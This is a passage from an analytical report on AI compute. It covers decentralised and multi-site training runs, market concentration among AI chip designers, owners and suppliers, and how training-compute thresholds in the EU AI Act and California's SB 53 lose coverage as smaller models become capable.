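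The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was well behind the leading models of its time. Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024, but that it might be "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

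Anyone could join the Covenant run, but few people have eight B200s, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method called pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next, so smaller machines can take part. The difficulty is the volume of intermediate results, which Orion-100B's system compressed 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes per transfer. Orion-100B ran on 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centres and stopped after about two days, so it tested the system but did not produce a usable model.

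Pluralis-8B was trained the same way, mostly on consumer GPUs. Over 40 days, 330 machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. Avraham and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the model, report that the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centralised run with the same design. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary people's hardware can train a language model, though the model is small and the run used less than half the compute of INTELLECT-1.

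0G Labs (2026) makes a still larger claim, that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary connections in July 2025. The company has promised to repeat the run in public and release the weights, but until then the main evidence is its own account.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well, works better over slow links. Most machines only have to generate attempts, and they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model while a new one downloads. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet. But the run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it did not include the initial training on text, which needs much more communication.

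Epoch AI thinks slow connections probably won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet, and that finding enough chips is the harder problem. In December 2025, the largest active network for such runs had about 1/300 of the effective speed of a leading data centre. Internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would match frontier runs in size after about five and a half years.

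Epoch concludes that training over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't catch up with training in large clusters this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days of work would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly enough to train GPT-4. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would have to reward its participants on a scale similar to Bitcoin's.

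More recent growth also looks slower. Compute rose eightfold in the 15 months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than the growth in compute for frontier training. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they provide no evidence that the gap with frontier training is closing.

### Several sites with one owner

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training distributed when a company trains one model across several of its own data centres, and decentralised when independent owners pool their machines. Many writers use "decentralised" for both.

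Large companies have good reasons to spread out a training run, such as the difficulty of getting five gigawatts of power in one place, which Transformer mentions. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would still draw more than 800 megawatts each on average, so the run would depend on very large clusters.

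Companies have already begun to train models across multiple sites. Lockwood notes in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini this way and that Nvidia has announced networking products for the purpose. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method reduced the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84.

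The method also reduces the training time lost to broken chips, which matters most to owners with the most chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue.

Splitting a training run across sites doesn't by itself change who owns the compute. A company that moves a run from one site to 12 of its own no longer needs a single giant site, but it still needs at least as many chips. Decentralised training could spread ownership more widely, though pooling machines doesn't guarantee it. Orion-100B's organisers rented GPUs in data centres from several providers, so the run was geographically spread out but cloud companies still owned the hardware.

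### Whether small models depend on large ones

Training a small model doesn't itself require a giant cluster. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about what INTELLECT-1 achieved, 1,000 of them can finish in three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1 million. Many organisations could afford this, even though the run would use 1.5 times as much compute as the Covenant-72B run.

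Small models may still depend on large clusters indirectly, because the best ones learn from larger models that do need such clusters. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with R1, described earlier, is strong evidence that a large teacher helps. It doesn't rule out a small model reaching the same level in another way, perhaps with more training or better data.

Covenant-72B is a partial counterexample, because about 99% of its training tokens were web text, which it learned from without a larger model to imitate. But the last 1% included synthetic text, the model is too big for most personal machines, and its results match those of models from 2023. It therefore doesn't show whether a developer can produce a competitive small model in 2026 without a larger one to imitate.

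Even if small models need large ones as teachers, a few teachers may be enough. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 training examples of 2,000 tokens each from a model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating them takes 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 hours of one H100's peak output. One large model can therefore teach thousands of small ones, and if its weights are public, the small models' developers don't need access to its owner's cluster. The need for teachers is a reason to keep training some large models, but the number of large training runs needn't grow with the number of small models.

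A controlled experiment could refute the claim that small models depend on large ones. Researchers would train two 8-billion-parameter models with the same design and the same compute. The first would learn partly from a leading large model, while the second would use nothing that a larger model had produced, including practice problems, sample answers and judgements about which web pages to keep. Both would then take new tests, with the same limit on the length of their answers. If the second model did as well as the first, the claim would be false. If it did worse, the researchers could keep training it until it caught up and measure the extra compute. Needing twice the compute would be a minor obstacle for most developers, but needing 100 times as much would again require a large cluster.

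## Who gains market power as chips diversify

A company has market power if it can charge high prices or set strict terms because its customers have no good alternative. In AI hardware, chip designers, chip owners, or the suppliers that every design relies on can have this power. A greater variety of chips could weaken the leading designer but leave the big owners and suppliers just as strong.

### Nvidia and the other designers

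Nvidia designed about half of the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025, and those chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the latest full breakdown by designer, covering shipments in the last quarter of 2025.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
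| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

The total in the last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration calculated by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal companies score 1,000 (10 × 10²). Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so Nvidia alone accounts for almost 90% of the total here. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The AI chip market scores about 4,800, nearly as much as a market split equally between two companies, which would score 5,000.

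Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change that conclusion. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model of TPU production and raised its estimate of the chips' total computing power by 36%. If Google's figure in the table were too low by the same proportion, the index would fall only to about 4,500.

Tom's Hardware's May 2026 survey of custom chips reports projections that Nvidia's share will shrink as its biggest customers design their own. Figures for computing power show little sign of this so far, since Nvidia's share of new compute in late 2025 was about the same as its share of all the compute shipped up to then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But sales of other chips are growing too. If total shipments grew 2.5-fold a year from the 4.5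 million H100-equivalents in the table, they reached about 9 million that quarter. The TPUs, at 2 million H100-equivalents, would then be 22% of the total, the same share as in late 2025. By the same calculation, they made up only 14% one quarter earlier, so a single strong quarter doesn't establish a trend.

Nvidia's lead is larger in long agentic tasks, the fastest-growing kind of work. By mid-2026, its Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for these tasks but 50% of peak arithmetic capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14% of the agentic capacity. These two agentic shares alone put market concentration above 5,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

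Nvidia's share is larger still by revenue, at 92% of the market in early 2026 according to The Indian Express' *Amazon and Google eat into Nvidia’s AI chip supremacy*. Price probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips approached $200 billion, around 16 times as much, yet it shipped only three times as much computing power as Google in the last quarter of that year. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue may include networking and other server parts.

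Profit margins are more direct evidence of market power than market shares. Epoch AI uses a gross margin of about 75% for Nvidia's GPUs, which means customers pay about four times what a chip costs to make. It estimates Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50–65%, so Google pays between two and three times the production cost. Both companies must fund research from these margins. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reported in August 2026 that some of Nvidia's biggest customers faced price rises of more than 15% for many servers with its chips. A company that feared losing those customers would be reluctant to raise prices so much, though higher memory costs may explain part of the increase.

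### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI calculates. Google owns the most, about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that TPUs make up about three-quarters of Google's holding, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Google's TPUs are therefore about 19% of the world's AI compute, so the most successful alternative to Nvidia's chips has mostly added to the largest owner's holdings.

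Ownership is still much less concentrated than design. Google holds 25% and the other four companies share 46%, with none holding more than Google. If those four had equal shares, the five companies would contribute about 1,150 points to the concentration index. The most unequal split possible would give about 1,700, and smaller owners would add a little. But these figures cover the world's stock, and a customer that needs 100,000 connected chips next year can choose among far fewer owners than the index suggests.

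Hyperscalers may not keep gaining market power. Nvidia said its sales to other data-centre customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026. In the quarter to July, hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of its sales and other AI customers for $40.3 billion, according to I/O Fund's *Nvidia fiscal Q2 answer to losing market share*. The investment site projects that the other customers will overtake the hyperscalers in early 2027, but that result follows from its assumption that their purchases will grow faster.

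Companies that use compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, together about 31% of the world's stock. OpenAI's and Anthropic's use grew faster than the world total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Renters this large can bargain by threatening to switch cloud providers, but in a shortage the owners decide who gets the next cluster.

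All these ownership figures are based on indirect evidence. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among customers using Nvidia's statements, analysts' reports and the customers' capital spending. It does not model chips smuggled into China. It also counts every TPU made through the end of 2025 as Google's, a method it will have to change now that Broadcom supplies some to Anthropic. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, and including them would raise the 71% slightly.

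The largest omission from Epoch's count is phones and laptops. If a billion of them each had an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second, the minimum for Microsoft's Copilot+ laptops, their combined peak would be about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as everything Epoch counts. Including them would halve the hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 36%. That would exaggerate what the devices can do, since they are idle most of the day, read memory slowly and can't easily work together on a large job. Still, ownership of all the hardware that can run AI is much more widely spread than ownership of the chips Epoch counts.

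### The suppliers behind every design

A buyer who switches from a GPU to a TPU still depends on the same suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all advanced AI processors, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits.

Chip designers compete for three scarce inputs, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks separately: advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the packaging that joins processors and memory into one unit. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that packaging had become a tighter limit than processor manufacturing. It puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging at about 60%, Broadcom's at 15% and AMD's at 11%. A competitor with a better chip can't take much business from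 Nvidia until it gets more of this capacity. But Nvidia's packaging share is slightly below its share of AI compute, so the figure doesn't show that Nvidia is reserving extra capacity to keep rivals out.

A few companies have alternatives to TSMC. Tesla has a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung to make its next AI chips, and Huawei relies on Chinese manufacturing. Most designers could not quickly replace TSMC with either option.

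Companies that develop custom chips also depend on design partners. Google decides on the overall architecture of a TPU, while Broadcom turns it into a detailed physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom and its competitor Marvell have roughly 95% of the market for this kind of partnership. The concentration index for that market is therefore at least about 4,500, the value if the two had equal shares. Companies that design their own chips to avoid depending on Nvidia thus buy design services in a market about as concentrated as the one for AI chips.

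| Custom chip | Design partners | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | Google, its cloud customers and outside buyers such as Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium | Marvell | Amazon and cloud customers such as Anthropic |
| Microsoft Maia | Marvell | Microsoft, partly to run OpenAI's models |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | Meta |
| OpenAI's first chip | Broadcom | OpenAI |

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom also helps customers raise money, and has teamed up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports. Google has reduced its dependence on Broadcom by bringing in MediaTek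 for the TPU v7 and signing a deal with Marvell in August 2026.

### How software ties users to a chip

The PyTorch toolkit runs each operation in a model by calling a kernel, a short program tuned to a particular kind of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, those kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving to another chip is fairly easy if its maker supplies good kernels for every operation in the model. If the developer wrote CUDA kernels to speed up an unusual step, somebody has to rewrite and retune them for the new chip.

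A customer who changes chips also needs to check the results, because the same weights may give different answers. Chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order matter. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the small numbers first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. On AI chips, the size of the rounding error depends on the number format, and a model repeats such sums many times in every layer.

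*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found accuracy varying by up to 9% and answers differing in length by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of hardware. It also cites a test in which one model's score on graduate-level science questions ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company hosted it. Faulty settings could easily explain a score near zero, so the range provides little evidence about the effect of chips alone, but it does give businesses a reason to repeat their tests after switching chips or hosts.

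A study published by Hugging Face searched the descriptions, code and research papers of 3,876 of the site's most downloaded models for signs of the hardware used to train them. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models and no sign of any hardware for at least 40%. Nvidia therefore appeared in at least 68% of the models with any sign of their training hardware. TPUs appeared mostly in Google's own models. Among well-known developers, only the Chinese company Zhipu AI disclosed in its documents that it had trained on Huawei's chips.

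The method may overcount models trained on Nvidia hardware, because it treats CUDA in the code as strong evidence of such training. Some developers might include CUDA instructions only to help users run a finished model. Companies also don't always publish which chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had public links to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither says which chips trained which model.

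Research papers show a similar pattern. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia's chips still dominate mentions in these papers, although mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year and mentions of Apple's rose from 741 to 998. Students and researchers learn on the hardware available to them, and the code they publish then works best on that hardware.

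Lock-in is weakest for the biggest customers. Anthropic can pay engineers to adapt its models to three families of chips and spread the cost over a huge number of answers. A company with a few hundred GPUs would save much less by switching, so it may stay with Nvidia and accept a price that Anthropic could refuse. Many smaller companies avoid the problem by buying answers from a cloud service, which then chooses the chip.

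### How variety can help buyers

A second supplier helps even a customer who keeps buying from the first, because a credible threat to switch can win better terms. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain from TPUs "even before turning one on".

Buyers don't have to design chips to get this benefit. Oracle has no AI chip of its own and buys from both Nvidia and AMD, and its first AMD order is for 50,000 MI450 processors, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware. Amazon's next Trainium chip is due to work with Nvidia's high-speed links, so that customers can combine Trainium and Nvidia hardware in one cluster.

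Google and Amazon are also becoming chip sellers. Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Google is supplying chips for data centres that Anthropic is building itself. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says Broadcom is already shipping TPUs for Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive said in July 2026 that its chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate company. These sales matter more for competition than Google's or Amazon's own use of the chips, because the chips reach companies that compete with Google and Amazon in AI.

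Open models give small buyers another option. Ríos and colleagues point out that people can now run these models on many kinds of hardware, including ordinary MacBooks, with little setup. Someone with a suitable laptop doesn't have to pay a high price for simple answers, and cloud companies that host the same open model have to compete with one another. Buyers have less protection from high prices when their work needs the best closed models.

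### How a few companies can stay in control

Many custom chips are available only from their owner, if at all. Meta uses its MTIA chips in its own services, and Microsoft runs Maia in its own data centres. Customers mostly rent Trainium through Amazon's cloud. Renters can't move the hardware to a cheaper data centre or sell it when they no longer need it. Software adapted to Trainium also ties them to Amazon, much as CUDA ties them to Nvidia.

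Anthropic's purchases are also weaker evidence of an open market than they look. Google and Amazon are its two largest investors, and both compete with it. As investors, they have reasons to offer Anthropic better terms than they would offer a start-up in which they hold no stake. Stronger evidence would be many unrelated companies buying TPUs for their own buildings.

Nvidia's big customers still buy its chips even though they have their own. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* reported in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud division planned to acquire another two million Nvidia GPUs, less than six months after it announced plans for one million. The division's customers still ask for GPUs, and Nvidia's chips suit almost every model.

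New chip designers often fail, even with plenty of money, and companies that are already rich are the most likely to survive such setbacks. Tesla closed its Dojo project in 2025 after years of work. Intel cut its shipment target for the Gaudi 3 by more than 30% in 2024 because customers found the software immature and demand fell short. Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran the company's AI services on a large scale, and the second arrived about six months late.

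Leading companies can also buy potential rivals or the services those rivals need. Nvidia absorbed much of Groq, whose fast chips offered an alternative for inference, in a $20 billion deal. Peake calls the deal an "acquihire", meaning that the buyer mainly wants the staff, while Air Street Press calls it an acquisition. The difference matters because hiring a company's engineers and licensing its technology may not trigger the merger review that buying the company would.

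The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face and promised to leave it open. Developers use Hugging Face to find models and download the software that runs them. Nvidia could keep every model public and still make new ones work on its GPUs first. It could also use Hugging Face's usage records to see which developers were trying other chips. The sources on the deal contain no evidence of either practice, but both would be cheaper ways for Nvidia to protect its lead than cutting prices.

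The concentration index would not reflect most of the effect of such deals. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their market shares. A merger of Nvidia and AMD would add 2 × 65.6 × 5.0, or about 660 points. If Nvidia bought a promising start-up with 0.5% of the market, the index would rise by only 66 points, less than the 100-point rise that the US guidelines treat as significant. Hugging Face doesn't design AI chips, so its purchase adds nothing.

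### Competition cases

Competition authorities have challenged some of Nvidia's deals and allowed others. In December 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the company from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among jobs. The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but expected customers to still have a choice of compatible software.

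In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law. The case concerned Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase with conditions. China and the United States were in dispute over chip exports at the time of the finding, so the case may reflect more than worries about competition.

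In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which buy its chips. Such an opinion can guide later cases but doesn't require companies to change anything.

All of these actions came before Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face. A review of the Hugging Face purchase could naturally start from the reasoning in the Run:ai case. An authority would ask whether developers could easily move to another site and whether Nvidia would gain by making other chips harder to use on Hugging Face. It could make the purchase conditional on equal technical support for other designers' chips, tested by an outside engineer.

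### Prices once chips are plentiful

A shortage makes competition hard to judge. When customers want more chips than factories can make, Nvidia, Google and AMD can each sell everything they produce at a high price. The 15% price rise in 2026 may therefore reflect scarcity more than a lack of rivals.

Nvidia's margin will be a better test of its market power once supply catches up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, it would sell for $25,600, and at 60% for $16,000. If competition from TPUs and AMD forces the margin down to 60%, buyers will get much cheaper compute even if Nvidia keeps most of the market. If the margin stays near 75% while chips sit unsold, the alternatives aren't good enough or customers can't easily switch to them.

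Cheaper chips could still leave ownership as concentrated as before, so the hyperscalers' 71% share should be tracked separately from chip prices. The terms of TPU sales would be especially informative. Google could publish the prices and delivery times it offers outside buyers, and an auditor could compare them with what Google's own AI teams get. If unrelated companies can buy TPUs on similar terms and install them wherever they like, Google's success in designing chips will help to spread ownership. If those companies have to wait longer or can only rent, most of the benefit will stay with Google.

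## Rules based on training compute when small models become capable

The main laws written for the most powerful AI models use training compute to define which models they cover. That was a reasonable test when only very large training runs produced very capable models. As smaller runs catch up, a model can fall below the compute limit and still have the abilities that worried lawmakers.

### Why regulators chose training compute

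*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes the practical advantages of compute thresholds. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, and an inspector can check the amount afterwards. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold does not affect universities, small companies or individual researchers.

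Training compute is simple to estimate in advance using the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta could have calculated this as soon as it had settled the model's size and data. Austria's regulator, RTR, gives the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

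Checking training compute from hardware use is less exact. The GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 allow at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' peak 8-bit speed, while the model's size and token count imply 3.3 × 10²⁴. An inspector who knew only the GPU-hours could rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 10²⁵.

10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million if H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed and rent for $2 an hour, as assumed earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

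### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Roughly, models above 10²³ FLOP that can do many kinds of task | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The above, plus risk assessment, adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reports |
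| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report with each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large developers | The same, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The above, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both.

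The EU figure is a presumption. A provider may argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities despite the compute, but it must prove this, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. A small model can therefore come under the strict rules, but only after someone has identified its capabilities.

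Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model safety and security (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). But much still depends on what companies declare. An open letter to EU leaders calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

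The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended many parts of the AI Act in July 2026, left the EU threshold in Article 51 unchanged (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February, a review of the threshold was reportedly among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

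### How fast a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train takes 10²⁵ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP. This reaches 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the original, when *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 ÷ log *r*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for it to halve | Time from 10²⁵ to 10²³ |
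|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 14 months | 7.8 years |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed to match a model trained at a rule's threshold could fall a hundredfold in less than three years or in almost eight. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) reports that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022.

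DeepSeek V3 gives a rough check. It was released 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the training compute, and was the better model. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by more than 2.9-fold a year between the two releases. GPT-4 is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and V3 is below it, so in less than two years the threshold no longer covered every model with at least GPT-4's capability.

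Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that a single rate of algorithmic progress fits all sizes of model. They attribute most of the measured gain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. They argue that progress for small models has been far slower than the usual estimate. But these estimates mostly cover the first stage of training, on ordinary text, and leave out much of the gain from distillation and from training models to reason, both of which have helped small models a great deal.

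The cost of training a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also get cheaper. Heim and Pilz estimate that computing per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, a capability that costs $14 million to train today would cost $140,000 in 4.2 years, or about $33,000 if computing per dollar also kept doubling every two years.

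### Large spenders still arrive first

Better methods and cheaper chips also help the companies that already spend the most. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that greater efficiency has both an "access effect", which lowers the investment needed to reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", which raises the capability that a given investment buys.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP can build in 4.2 years what a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can just manage today. By then, the larger developer can use the same 10²⁶ FLOP to build a model that would take 10²⁸ today, so it stays ahead. If it also raises its compute fivefold a year, as leading companies have done on average since 2020, its advantage in compute grows from 100-fold to 2,500-fold in two years, unless the smaller developer also uses more.

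New dangers should therefore appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most, then spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown call the time in between the critical period. They favour mandatory tests of large developers' models for dangerous capabilities. They also want these developers to report worrying results, decide carefully about release, keep security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the weights, and warn governments about what smaller groups will soon be able to do.

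Once thousands of smaller groups can reach the capability, a regulator can't supervise them in the same way, so much of the effort has to go into reducing the harm. A company whose new model is good at finding software flaws could use it to find and repair them during the critical period, before weaker models can exploit them. Biology may offer no comparable defence. If a capability strongly favours attackers, Heim and Pilz think governments should consider tighter control of access to compute, which could delay the capability's spread.

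The model assumes that everyone gets the efficiency gains equally and that budgets stay constant. If the leading developers kept their methods secret, their advantage would last longer. Publishing an AI model's weights ends the critical period at once, because nobody else then has to train one. Even without publication, the period may be short. On common tests, AI models that fit on a gaming GPU have trailed the leading ones by 6 to 12 months, far less than the 4.2 years in the example. The gap is this small partly because large models help to train the smaller ones.

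Some dangerous models also need little compute to train. Heim and Pilz mention specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

### What a count of training operations misses

Compute thresholds are easy to criticise over distillation, because the count for a small "student" model normally includes its own training but not the much larger amount of compute used to train its teacher. An article by Epoch AI and people at Google DeepMind gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Google is subject to these laws, so its staff have an interest in the question, but the accounting problem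 is real. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text. It's less clear how to count a model that builds practice tasks for another model, or a reward model, which scores the answers of the model being trained during reinforcement learning.

Reasoning training improves a model unusually much for the compute it uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA-Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 is GPT-4o with extra training that used less than 10% of the original compute. If so, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 10% for reasoning, and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. In 2025 the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so it was on course to become a large part of the total. Even then, two models with the same total could differ a lot in ability, depending on how their developers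 divided the compute between reasoning and earlier training.

Part of o1's improvement comes from longer answers, which use compute at inference that doesn't count towards any training threshold. A user can have a model try a problem 100 times and keep the best attempt, or connect it to a web browser and a programming environment, without adding to its training compute. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that spreading a training run over many sites could also weaken rules tied to the size of a single cluster.

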